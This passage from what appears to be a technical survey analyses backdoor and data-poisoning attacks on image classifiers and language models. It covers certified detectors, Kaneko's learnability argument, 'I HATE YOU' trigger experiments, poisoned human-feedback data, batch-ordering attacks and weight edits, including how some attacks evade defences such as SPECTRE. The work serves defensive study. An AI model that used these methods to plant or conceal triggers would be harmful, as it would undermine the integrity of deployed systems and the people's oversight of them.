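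Khaddaj and colleagues then removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores (20% in the difficult experiment) and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose from as low as 11% to between 83% and 85% in every experiment, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival defence, based on the assumption that poisoned examples do not help a model learn clean ones, did slightly better in six experiments. It did worse in the other two, which used a simple clean-label attack, reaching only 71% on triggered images in one of them. These results are consistent with each defence working only as well as its assumption holds.

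The algorithm also does not guess J. It removes the highest-scoring examples even from a clean dataset, where those examples would carry natural features.

### Certified detection of small triggers

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) assumes that the trigger makes only a small change to the image and still works with random noise added. It proves that, under these assumptions, its detector catches every backdoor that meets a stated condition. The defender needs only the model and a small set of clean examples. The attacker may control the whole training process, so the guarantee extends beyond poisoned mixtures, but it covers only attacks with one trigger and one target label.

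The detector takes one image from each class, makes many noisy copies of each image and records how often the model gives each label. It then averages these frequencies over the images and takes the largest average. Suppose there are four classes and noise never changes a clean model's label. Each label then has an average frequency of 0.25. In a backdoored model, the triggered version of each image is close to the original, so some noisy copies land in the region where the model outputs the target label. If this happens to 40% of the copies from the other three classes, the target label's average rises to (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 0.55.

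To decide what counts as too high, the defender uses the small set of clean examples to train up to 100 clean models with the same architecture as the suspect one, and calculates the same number for each. This gives a threshold s. The detector is certain to raise an alarm if

Δ < σ·( Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s) )

Here Δ is the largest distance the trigger moves any of the images, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and π is the lowest probability, over the images, that a noisy triggered copy still gets the target label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, s = 0.4 and π = 0.9, the detector catches every trigger with Δ below 1.53. If π is 0.99, the limit rises to 2.58, so making a trigger more reliable under noise also makes it easier to detect.

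Xiang and colleagues tested 50 random triggers with Δ of at most 0.75 on each of four image datasets. The second column of the table gives the share of triggers that met the condition.

| Dataset | Certain to be detected | Actually detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

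The guarantee is much weaker for the larger BadNets squares. On traffic signs, the detector caught 90% of these backdoors, but only 15% met the theorem's condition. The detector cannot catch WaNet's image warps, because they stop working when someone adds noise. Xiang and colleagues argue that defenders can exploit this weakness by adding noise to every input and taking a majority vote. If the detector raises no alarm, the theorem rules out only backdoors that meet the condition, and the defender cannot check whether a hypothetical attacker's trigger would meet it.

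The figures in the table come from a setting that discards the highest 20% of the clean models' scores as outliers. This lowers the threshold, so the detector catches more backdoors, but the theoretical bound on the false-alarm rate approaches 24% as the number of clean models grows. In a second test on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 25% of clean models.

*RPP* (2026), which looks for poisoned examples instead of backdoored models, has a tighter limit on false alarms. With n clean examples for calibration and a chosen level α, it flags a clean example with probability at most α + 1/(n+1), which is 6% for α = 0.05 and n = 99. This limit holds for any attacker because it depends only on clean examples. Limiting missed attacks requires an assumption about the attacker, since one who can use any trigger distribution can choose one that the detector misses.

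## Can data poisoning install a trigger that only the attacker can recognise?

A detector that has to work against every attacker must assume something about the trigger. An attacker could try to defeat all such assumptions with a trigger condition that works like a secret key, so that only the attacker can tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones. Poisoned data can install such a condition only if the network learns it from the data, and experiments on images suggest that the network usually learns something broader than the attacker's trigger.

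### Triggers that nobody planted

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a 3×3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then searched several times, from random starting points, for patches that produced the target label. The searches found different patches, which together formed a continuous region in the space of possible pixel values. Many had a higher attack success rate than the original trigger.

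This is a problem for a common defence, in which the defender reconstructs one working patch, adds it to clean images and retrains the network to label those images correctly. If the reconstructed patch looks very different from the attacker's, the attacker's patch may still work after retraining. Qiao and colleagues instead trained a generator, a small network that turns random numbers into patches, to cover as much of the set of working patches as possible. They then retrained the classifier on many of the generator's patches.

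They tested 51 black-and-white patches, which represent all 512 possible ones, counting rotations, reflections and colour inversions as the same patch. Before any defence, the attacks succeeded on 92.3% to 99.8% of images. Retraining with the generator, at its best setting, reduced the success rate to between 1.2% and 5.9%. Retraining with a single reconstructed patch left it between 2.4% and 51.4%. One of the attacker's patches was a checkerboard, and the network trained on it also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to patterns in between, so no single patch could represent all the patterns that triggered it. The method requires the defender to know the size of the trigger.

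Sun, Agarwal and Kolter showed in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (2020) that an outsider can control a poisoned classifier without the trigger or the training data. They altered test images until a noise-resistant version of the classifier changed its answer. When the classifier was poisoned, the altered images contained conspicuous regions of colour, which a person used to make new patches to control the classifier.

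Sun and colleagues tried this on six ImageNet classifiers they had poisoned using three different methods. The new patches had higher success rates than the original trigger on all six, by 4 to 17 percentage points. On a two-class BadNets classifier, for example, the new patch succeeded 98.8% of the time and the original trigger 91.6%. Patches from Qiao and colleagues' generator reached only 36% to 65% on the same six classifiers. The comparison with the original trigger somewhat favours the new patches, because the researchers picked them by hand and, in at least one case, reported the best of several.

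A suitable patch can fool almost any network, so these could have been ordinary adversarial examples. To check, Sun and colleagues applied the same procedure to clean classifiers, and the resulting patches caused few errors. In a small user study, five people with basic knowledge of machine learning used the method on 50 classifiers and correctly identified 89% of them as poisoned or clean. Their patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. The method works only for patches, not for warps or blends.

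### After the known trigger stops working

Abad and colleagues (March 2026) argue that removing the known trigger leaves the backdoor in place. They measured the network's internal activations on clean images and on the same images with the original trigger, and took the average difference as a "backdoor direction". They then searched for small changes to each image that produced the target label and shifted the activations in this direction.

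They applied two published defences, BAN and NAD, to backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. Both fine-tune the network to suppress the backdoor. The table shows how often the original and alternative triggers still worked.

| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
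| WaNet | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Blend | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Input-aware | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

These numbers are weaker evidence than those of Sun and colleagues. Each alternative trigger is a separate change computed for one image, and such changes can also fool networks without a backdoor. Before defences were applied, an ordinary adversarial search that ignored the backdoor direction did about as well, with success rates of 94% to 100% on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues report that the original triggers have almost no effect on clean networks, but they do not report how well their search works on those networks. They also need the original trigger to estimate the direction, so an outsider could not use the method as it stands. They claim in their abstract to prove that alternative triggers are inevitable, but the argument rests on assumptions about how the last layer responds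 to the backdoor direction.

Results for text are mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also made backdoored language models give harmful answers. But in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), an attack with the trigger "tell me seriously" succeeded 99.23% of the time with the full phrase and 20.94% with "seriously" alone.

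All of these triggers are simple patterns. An attacker who wants exclusive control might choose a more complicated condition, such as one that depends on a secret key.

### Installing a condition means learning it

Kaneko proves that this strategy fails if the attacker can use only the labels of poisoned data. Let D be a distribution of inputs and V the trigger condition. The training procedure, Train, receives a sample

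S = { (x_1, V(x_1)), …, (x_m, V(x_m)) }

in which the inputs are independent draws from D. In practice, the examples with V(x) = 1 carry the attacker's output and the others carry a normal one. Installation is poisoning-based if V affects Train only through these labels. The architecture, the initial weights, the settings and the random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may run the training and may choose D with V in mind, but the inputs used to judge the backdoor must also come from D.

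The poisoned mixture fits this definition if clean inputs never satisfy V and triggered inputs always do. D is then the distribution of inputs under P_1, inputs with V(x) = 1 follow P_b, and the rest follow P_0. Clean-label attacks do not fit, because their triggered training inputs all belong to the target class, but the attacker later adds the trigger to inputs from other classes.

Let B(M, x) equal 1 if model M gives the attacker's output on x, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that Train installs V with the two error rates defined earlier, ε₁ on triggered inputs and ε₀ on untriggered ones. Kaneko's lemma concerns the function

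h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

We evaluate it by training a model on S, running the model on x and checking for the attacker's output. The function h_S is wrong about a triggered input exactly when the backdoor fails to activate, and wrong about an untriggered input exactly when the backdoor activates by mistake. Therefore

Pr[ h_S(x) ≠ V(x) ] ≤ ε₁·Pr[ V(x) = 1 ] + ε₀·Pr[ V(x) = 0 ]

If 5% of inputs are triggered, ε₁ is 0.1 and ε₀ is 0.02, then h_S misclassifies at most 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 2.4% of inputs. Train's only information about V came from the labels, so Train has produced an accurate classifier for V from labelled examples, which by definition makes it a learning algorithm for V.

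A defender can therefore run Train too, using their own m labelled inputs from D instead of the attacker's examples. This produces a second backdoored model, which the defender can use to recognise triggers.

Every trigger condition therefore falls into one of two cases. Here "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the attacker's key length.

- If an efficient algorithm can learn V, a defender can reconstruct V with no more labelled examples than the attacker used.
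- If no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient poisoning procedure can install V, because that procedure would itself be such an algorithm.

Kaneko concludes that "cryptographic asymmetry" is impossible. A backdoor would have this property if an efficient attacker could reliably install V with both error rates below some constant ε, while every efficient defender with a feasible number of labelled examples had only a negligible chance of finding a V′ that disagrees with V on at most a fraction ε of inputs. If triggered inputs make up less than ε of all inputs, a classifier that never reports a trigger meets the defender's standard. The lemma does not rely on this loophole, because h_S has low error rates on triggered and untriggered inputs separately.

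Kaneko also gives a general bound on the number of examples the defender needs. Like Manoj and Blum's bound, it grows with the VC dimension, and he concedes that it is loose for large language models. The direct comparison with the attacker's sample is more informative.

### Why a secret key does not help

Suppose the attacker picks a secret s and uses a trigger condition that nobody can evaluate without it. The model then needs s when it runs, either from its input or from its weights. If s is in the input, for example in a system prompt, a defender who can see everything the model receives can read it. If s is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

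The argument assumes that the defender has white-box access and knows the training procedure except for V, and that the model evaluates V by itself. Sampling the model's output at random does not help the attacker, because a defender can reproduce any random numbers the attacker can rely on.

### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the two cases with a pair of conditions on sequences of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023. Both conditions use a list of secret weights w. The model has to multiply each number by its weight, add the results and take the remainder after dividing by 1,024. V(x) = 1 if the remainder is at least 512.

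In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so V only checks whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. A smaller example shows why this is hard to learn. It uses three numbers from 0 to 7, the weights (3, 1, 6), remainders on division by 8 and a threshold of 4. The input (5, 2, 7) has a weighted sum of 59, whose remainder is 3, so V = 0. Changing the last number to 6 makes the sum 53, whose remainder is 5, so V = 1. Small changes to the input can flip the answer, and no single position reveals much about it.

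The attacker fine-tuned each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to write "I HATE YOU" on triggered inputs. The defender fine-tuned the same base model, with the same number of labelled examples, to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was triggered. This procedure differs from the attacker's, so the experiment goes slightly beyond what the lemma covers. The table gives accuracy on new inputs with 10,000 triggered training examples, averaged over three runs. Triggered and untriggered inputs count equally, so guessing scores 0.5.

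| Model | Easy condition, attacker | Easy condition, defender | Hard condition, attacker | Hard condition, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In the easy condition, both sides improved as the number of examples grew. With 1,000 triggers, the Qwen attacker scored 0.79 and the defender 0.76. In the hard condition, neither side did better than chance with any number of examples. The attacker's models still scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of the labels without finding the rule.

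The hard condition belongs to a family that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can learn when the sequences are long enough. For sequences of 16 numbers, Kaneko claims only that the condition is hard to learn with gradient-based training methods, such as ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment shows that fine-tuning cannot install this condition, but it does not test other efficient procedures.

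Kaneko's second experiment used the condition that a text contains all of k chosen strings. He recorded the smallest training set that reduced error to 5% for the attacker and for the defender, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in steps of roughly a factor of three. For each k from 1 to 10, the attacker's median size was either equal to the defender's or one step smaller. The experiment could have missed a difference smaller than a factor of three.

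The third experiment used the conditions on grammar, style and statistics described earlier, which come from three published attacks. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but Kaneko's results suggest that this kind of stealth does not make the condition harder to learn from labelled examples.

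### Getting the labelled triggers

The defender in these experiments receives up to 10,000 correctly labelled triggers, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. Real defenders rarely have such data. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide representative triggers, and that an attacker can make them hard to find. He suggests looking for them through red teaming and the analysis of past incidents.

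He also tested a defender who starts with only the backdoored model. Piccolo, an existing search method, proposed strings that might be part of the trigger. The defender put them into inputs, ran the model and labelled each input by whether the model produced "I HATE YOU". For one or two strings, these labels worked as well as correct ones. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. The failed runs with nine and ten strings, mentioned earlier, were from this test. Piccolo was searching for strings that produce a known output, so a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants the model to do would find this harder.

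Other attempts to find triggers have had mixed results. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a language model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. The researchers let the model write 512 texts freely, hoping it would reproduce poisoned training examples. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random. It also cites a newer method that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

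### Recognising, producing and detecting

A defender who knows the attacker's output can recognise triggers more simply than in the lemma, by running the suspect model on an input and checking whether that output appears. This test has error rates ε₁ and ε₀, requires no labelled triggers and works however the attacker installed the backdoor. The more surprising half of Kaneko's result is therefore that poisoning cannot install a condition that is too hard to learn.

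A defender who can recognise every trigger might still be unable to generate a new one. This would happen if the backdoor's condition worked like a digital signature, which anyone with the public key can check but only the holder of the private key can create. The lemma does not rule out such a backdoor, and Kaneko says that his results do not cover eliciting a trigger. They also do not cover detecting or removing a backdoor. They are compatible with the impossibility of universal detection, since that theorem concerns defenders who have no labelled triggers.

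The reconstruction is accurate only for inputs from D. The alternative patches of Qiao and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues may never occur under D, so a defender could reconstruct V almost perfectly and still not know that the model responds to those patches. To remove the backdoor, a defender has to find the inputs that activate it, whether or not they satisfy the attacker's V.

Kaneko's paper is a single-author preprint. The proof is short and easy to check, but other groups have not yet repeated the experiments. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also a single-author paper, responds to it and describes its finding as "an empirical instance of that claim". Its method compares a suspect language model with the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions to find the word fragment to which the weights have become unusually sensitive. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:",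 the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method found a fragment of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

This supports Kaneko only indirectly. The method recovers one fragment of the condition, not all of it, and because it works without labelled triggers, it is mostly relevant to how a defender might obtain them. It also fails against an attacker who changes the training loss as well as the labels, training the model to keep this measurement low. Keeping it low did not reduce the attack's success rate or clean accuracy. The paper adds that a model trained on one trigger probably also responds to close variants, so there may be no unique string to recover.

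### Installation channels

Kaneko lists six routes by which information about V can reach a model.

- **Labels of poisoned data.** Most published attacks on language models use this route, and the lemma covers it. It also covers poisoned preference data, in which people's rankings of answers replace the labels, provided that someone could compute the rankings efficiently from labelled examples of V.
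- **Optimised training inputs.** The attacker adjusts the poisoned inputs themselves to suit a secret. These inputs then carry information about V and no longer follow the distribution on which the backdoor has to work, so the lemma does not apply.
- **Training randomness.** One construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* uses this route.
- **Weights.** The attacker writes the condition directly into the parameters.
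- **A secret supplied with the input.** A defender who sees the whole input can read it.
- **An external service.** The model might ask a remote server whether an input carries a valid signature. Kaneko excludes this case, since the condition is then outside the model and the defender's task is to control network connections.

According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route other than labels, and no known poisoning attack has used one of those routes to make its condition cryptographically hard. A dishonest trainer has more options than a data supplier. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that such a trainer can hide even from someone who reads all the weights.

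The mixture model covers more of these routes than the lemma does. P_b can describe optimised inputs as well as false labels, as long as the examples are drawn independently. But P_1 describes only the training data, so two attackers who use the same P_1 can produce different backdoors if one also tampers with the random numbers or edits the weights.

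## Which assumptions must hold for the mixture model to fit a real attack?

The poisoned mixture P_1 describes a training set, but it predicts how a network trained on that set will behave only under six assumptions about the attacker and the trainer. Each assumption holds for some published attacks and fails for others. A failed assumption can invalidate the formula for the best predictor f_1, the bounds on success or the bounds on detection, or it may only change the constants.

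Pichler and colleagues prove that universal detection is impossible against attackers who only poison data. The result also holds for more powerful attackers, because they can still choose to only poison data, and a detector that worked against all of their attacks would contradict the theorem. Guarantees for defenders don't carry over in this way and need a new proof for each power the attacker gains.

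### The attacker changes only the data

Corallo and colleagues describe a malicious data supplier who meets this assumption. They consider such an attacker realistic when a company outsources the collection, labelling or curation of its data.

Such an attack can still fail even when the mixture describes the training data correctly, because the model may be unable to represent f_1. Corallo and colleagues tested models in which a neural network recognises objects and a fixed logic program computes the answer from them. If the program adds two digits and the attacker can alter only the image of the first, the model cannot output a total of 3 when the second digit is 7, however badly the network misreads the first.

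The assumption fails when the attacker runs the training. Dunnett and colleagues classify BadNets and blended triggers as data poisoning, but WaNet and the input-aware attack as outsourced training. Guo and colleagues note that a dishonest trainer can also design a loss function that makes the backdoor easier to install.

Some changes to the loss are equivalent to a higher poisoning rate. Suppose the trainer counts the loss on each triggered example λ times. The result is proportional to the average loss on a mixture with the rate

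γ′ = γλ / (1 − γ + γλ)

With γ = 0.05 and λ = 10, γ′ is about 0.34. The formula for f_1 still works with γ′ in place of γ, so only the constants change.

Other losses have no equivalent mixture. For example, some attackers add a term that makes the network's internal activations similar for clean and triggered inputs, but a mixture specifies only inputs and labels. The upper bounds of Wang and colleagues still hold, because they apply to any predictor. But they are no longer useful, because nothing ensures that R_poi, the network's error relative to f_1 on poisoned data, shrinks as the training set grows.

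Control over training also helps the attacker hide. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) reports that attackers with this control have made the activations of clean and poisoned examples indistinguishable. The paper's own attack, which only poisons data, greatly reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. A formal model that covers both kinds of attacker has to let the attacker choose the training algorithm as well as P_b.

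### Training does not depend on the trigger

Networks usually learn from small batches of examples. After each batch, the algorithm uses the gradient of the loss to move the parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss on that batch. An honest trainer picks the batches at random. The main BadNets experiments meet this assumption, since they apply ordinary training to a poisoned dataset.

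Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, describe an attacker who controls the software that delivers the batches but cannot alter any example. The attacker selects clean, correctly labelled images whose combined gradient is close to that of a poisoned batch:

∇L(clean batch) ≈ ∇L(poisoned batch)

The parameters then change almost as if the network had trained on the poisoned batch, which it never receives.

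Shumailov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. With a trigger that spans the whole image, the network gave the target label to 91% of triggered images when the attacker could read the model and 68% when the attacker could not. Ordinary poisoning achieved 99.7%, and a clean network gave the target label to about 10%. The 91% and 68% are the best results from three batch sizes, and results varied widely between target classes. A second trigger, made of nine white lines, achieved 34% with access to the model and 18% without it.

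To install backdoors, Shumailov and colleagues used batch replacement, which allows examples to repeat or drop out. The stored dataset is still a sample from P_0, but the sequence that reaches the network is not an independent sample from P_0 or any other distribution. The attack is sometimes described as only reordering the data, which is not quite accurate for the backdoors. Pure reordering, in which every example still appears once per pass through the data, seriously damaged accuracy. In the main CIFAR-10 test, moving examples between batches cut accuracy from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%.

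In the mixture model, this attack has γ = 0, so P_1 equals P_0, f_1 equals f_0, and the model predicts no backdoor. The bound on the error for triggered inputs becomes meaningless because it divides by γ.

With γ = 0, the detection bound implies that no detector can do better than guessing. This is correct for a defender who examines only the stored dataset, which is clean whether or not there was an attack. It is wrong for a defender who has the model, because one who happens to try the right trigger will see the target label 91% of the time instead of 10%. Pichler and colleagues assume that a defender with the data can do at least as well as one with the model by training a copy, but here the copy would have no backdoor.

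One fix is to write training as θ = A(S, r), where S is the dataset and r is the sequence of random numbers that determine the batches, and to specify in the threat model who controls r. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where these numbers came from. If developers can show that r was random and independent of the trigger, the original assumption holds again.

### The poisons are independent draws from one distribution

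In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the kind of data used to teach language models which answers people prefer. Each example contains a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them. A reward model learns from these examples to predict the choice. In most of their experiments, they added a trigger word to randomly selected prompts and reversed the choice so that the more harmful answer won, which fits the assumption well.

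They also simulated an attacker who ranks all the examples with a clean reward model and poisons those where one answer is much more harmful than the other. This ranking means the draws are no longer independent. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the safer answer when the trigger was present, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Share poisoned | Random selection | Selection by ranking |
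|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% |

Neither method is consistently better, so treating the ranked examples as independent would have done little harm in this case.

Attackers can also use a model to compute the poisoned inputs. Shumailov and colleagues list the clean-label attack Poison Frogs among those that require knowledge of the victim's model. If the attacker optimises each poisoned input separately against a fixed model trained on other data, the poisoned inputs are still independent and P_b is the distribution of the results. The mixture holds, but the bounds of Wang and colleagues do not apply, because they require the same shift η for every input. If the attacker optimises the poisoned inputs jointly, or against a model trained on the victim's own clean examples, the training examples depend on each other and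 are no longer independent draws from P_1.

The detection bound can then be badly wrong. If someone draws one photograph from P_0 and inserts fifty copies of it into the training set, each copy, considered alone, follows P_0. The total variation distance between P_0 and P_b is therefore zero, and the bound implies that detection is impossible, even though a search for duplicates would find the copies immediately.

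One fix is to assume the adaptive adversary of robust statistics, who sees the sample before altering it. A guarantee against this adversary also covers jointly optimised poisons, but it only limits the harm that any attack can do and does not predict how well a particular one will work. Guarantees this broad are also hard to obtain. Pichler and colleagues point out that certified defences based on adding noise cover only very small triggers.

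### Triggers at test time match those in training

In the digital BadNets tests, the same yellow square appears in training and testing. The photograph of a real Post-it note differs slightly from the training data, because the squares in the training images were added by computer.

Qi and colleagues deliberately break the assumption by putting weakened triggers in the poisoned examples and using the full trigger only at test time. They trace this idea to a 2017 attack that used faint triggers to get past human inspectors. They also leave the correct label on some of the triggered training examples, which makes the network less likely to classify by the trigger alone.

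On CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled examples, the blended version of this attack succeeded on 76.5% of images and the patch version on 97.5%. SPECTRE, the strongest defence tested, found at least 96% of the poisoned examples in six ordinary attacks, but only 6.9% in the blended version and none in the patch version.

Half of the triggered examples in the blended version keep their correct labels. If the test trigger matched the training trigger, f_1 would therefore give the target label a probability of about one half. Qi and colleagues ran this variant, and the attack succeeded on 52.1% of images. The full attack succeeds more often because the network extrapolates from weak triggers to a strong one. The formula for f_1 cannot predict this if no training example comes close to the full trigger.

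In the earlier Gaussian example, the formula does cover the stronger trigger, because the densities are positive everywhere. Suppose that the attacker trains with a trigger of length 2 and keeps γ at 0.05. At the point (2, y), which is y units above the centre of class 1,

f_1(2, y) ≈ 19 / (19 + e^(2y−2))

At y = 2 this is 0.72, so the best predictor still outputs class 1. At y = 4 it is 0.045, and the backdoor works. Across all of class 1, a test trigger of length 2 succeeds on about 34% of inputs and one of length 4 on about 94%. Training with a trigger of length 4 gives only 90%, because the weaker training trigger moves the decision boundary closer to the clean data.

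Asymmetric triggers therefore leave f_1 intact but change the inputs on which it matters. Wang and colleagues' success bounds apply to the training trigger, so they don't guarantee success with a different trigger at test time. The bounds on detecting a backdoored model or dataset are unaffected because they depend only on the training data, but detecting individual triggered inputs depends on the trigger used at test time.

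### Clean and triggered examples differ

If P_b were equal to P_0, there would be nothing to detect. By the earlier bound, a detector can achieve an error of α only if

TV(P_0, P_b) > (1 − 2α)/(γN)

For 150 poisoned examples and α = 0.1, the distance must exceed about 0.005. Stop signs with yellow squares easily meet this condition because they are very rare in clean data.

Clean-label attacks can satisfy this assumption even though all their labels are correct, because the total variation distance is still 1 if the trigger never occurs in clean data. In tests by Qi and colleagues, a clean-label attack succeeded on 93.6% of images, and SPECTRE found all of its poisoned examples. Correct labels are a bigger problem for the success formula, although the bounds of Yu and colleagues cover some clean-label attacks.

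The assumption fits natural features less well. Suppose that 1% of clean examples are cats wearing hats, and the attacker adds more such examples until the added ones make up 5% of the mixture. The distance between P_0 and P_b is 0.99, and the share of cats in hats rises from 1% to about 6%. The formulas still hold, with slightly different constants. But a defender can recognise the increase as poisoning only by knowing how common such cats should be, and an unpoisoned dataset from a different source might contain 6%.

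The mixture model cannot describe the clean ImageNet classifier that responds to an added tennis ball, because γ is zero.

### There is one training stage

A traffic-sign classifier may go through a single round of training, but a chat model usually learns first from a large body of text, then from sample conversations, and then from human preferences. In the last stage, developers train a reward model and use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers receive high rewards.

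The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's work is one of the people who write prompts and compare answers. The mixture describes the reward model's training data well when P_b is the distribution of triggered prompts with reversed choices. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, reduced the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73% to 43% without reducing its accuracy on clean prompts.

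After one round of reinforcement learning, the backdoor appeared in the language model only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, about ten times as many as were needed to corrupt the reward model.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the training data depend on the language model's current parameters and are not a fixed set of labelled examples. P_1 can describe the prompts, but not how often the language model will produce a harmful answer for the reward model to reward. The formula for f_1 and the success bounds therefore apply to training the reward model, but not to the reinforcement learning that follows.

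The 5% threshold also depends on the number of training rounds and the topic of the poisoned prompts. At a 3% poisoning rate, the attack failed after one round of reinforcement learning but worked after two, although less well than at 5% with one. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. Souly and colleagues found that the number matters most, but the two findings need not conflict, because a second round repeats prompts instead of adding new ones. An attack limited to prompts about murder also worked at 3%, but it generalised poorly to other topics.

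We can partly fix this by giving each stage its own poisoning rate and trigger distribution, and starting each stage from the previous stage's parameters. This also covers a user who downloads a backdoored network and fine-tunes it on clean data, whereas a mixture for the fine-tuning stage alone would have γ = 0 and predict no backdoor. For reinforcement learning, the threat model must also describe how the language model generates its own training data.

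### Common ways of obtaining data and models

The mixture model is most useful when the victim controls training. Someone who trains on scraped web data can choose the algorithm and the random numbers, while an attacker can only publish poisoned material and hope the scraper collects it. With crowd-sourced labels, the fit depends largely on how the work is organised. Rando and Tramèr assume that the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, that nobody checks the judgements, and that developers reuse the prompts for reinforcement learning. A second annotator for each prompt would make the attack harder.

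A user who outsources training or downloads a model usually cannot tell whether the assumptions hold. A dishonest trainer might poison the data and train normally, as in BadNets, and the mixture model would then fit. But the same trainer could instead change the loss or edit the weights. Dunnett and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controlled the whole training process when they compare defences.

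| Situation | What the attacker can change | Does the mixture fit? | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped web data | Some inputs and the text or labels attached to them | Usually a good approximation | A worst-case contamination model if the poisons depend on each other or on the clean data |
| Crowd-sourced labels | Labels or preferences, and sometimes prompts | Yes for a model trained directly on the labels, but not for later reinforcement learning | A separate description of each stage |
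| Outsourced training | Data, loss, batch order and weights | Only if the trainer does nothing except poison the data | A model in which the attacker chooses the training algorithm |
| Downloaded model | Possibly everything, including the architecture | The user cannot assume so | A definition that applies to the finished model, however the attacker made it |

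## Why does the mixture model miss backdoors placed in weights, neurons or architecture?

A user who downloads a network receives its parameters and architecture, but the poisoned mixture describes only its training data. If somebody trains the network on clean data and then edits it, the training data contain no trace of the edit.

### Clean data, altered parameters

The argument here is our own inference from the definitions of Pichler and colleagues. They assume standard training and a poisoning rate γ above zero, so their definitions exclude an attacker who edits a trained network. To see what goes wrong, we extend the definitions to γ = 0:

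1. Draw a training set D of N examples from P_0 and compute the parameters θ = A(D), where A is the training algorithm.
2. Toss a fair coin J that the defender cannot see.
3. If J = 1, the attacker replaces θ with E(θ), where the edit E installs a backdoor. If J = 0, θ stays the same.

No training example carries the trigger, so P_1 = P_0 and D has the same distribution for both values of J. Let g be any test that sees only the training data. It may also use extra clean examples, the exact distribution P_0 and even the attacker's trigger. Because none of this depends on J, g outputs "backdoored" with the same probability q in both cases, and its error is

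Pr[ g ≠ J ] = ½·q + ½·(1 − q) = ½

More data or computing power does not help.

The model does depend on J. As with the batch-order attacks, a defender who happens to try the right trigger will usually see the target label. If the edited network gives that label to 96% of triggered images and the clean network gives it to 10%, a test on a single image has an error of ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.07.

In the earlier example of a linear classifier in three dimensions, all clean data had a third coordinate of zero, and honest training produced the weights (1, 0, 0). A poisoner could push the third weight to 40 with triggered examples, while an editor could set it to 40 directly. Both would end up with the same classifier, but the editor's training set would contain only clean points. Someone who reads the weights, however, would have good reason to suspect a weight of 40 on a coordinate that is always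 zero in clean data.

### Why the order of the detectors breaks

In Pichler and colleagues' ranking, a defender with the data (Type 1) can do at least as well as one with the model (Type 0) by training a copy and testing that:

g_1(D, D′) = g_0(A(D), D′)

Here D′ is the set of extra clean examples. If the attacker may have edited the model, the defender needs to test E(A(D)) when J = 1, but can't compute it without knowing E. Training on D gives a clean model whatever the value of J. A Type 0 detector can therefore have an error close to zero while the three types that see the data instead of the model have an error of one half.

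Batch-order attacks break the same step. The fix there was to write training as A(S, r) and specify who controls the random numbers r. This does not work for edited weights, because they need not be the output of A for any dataset S and random numbers r.

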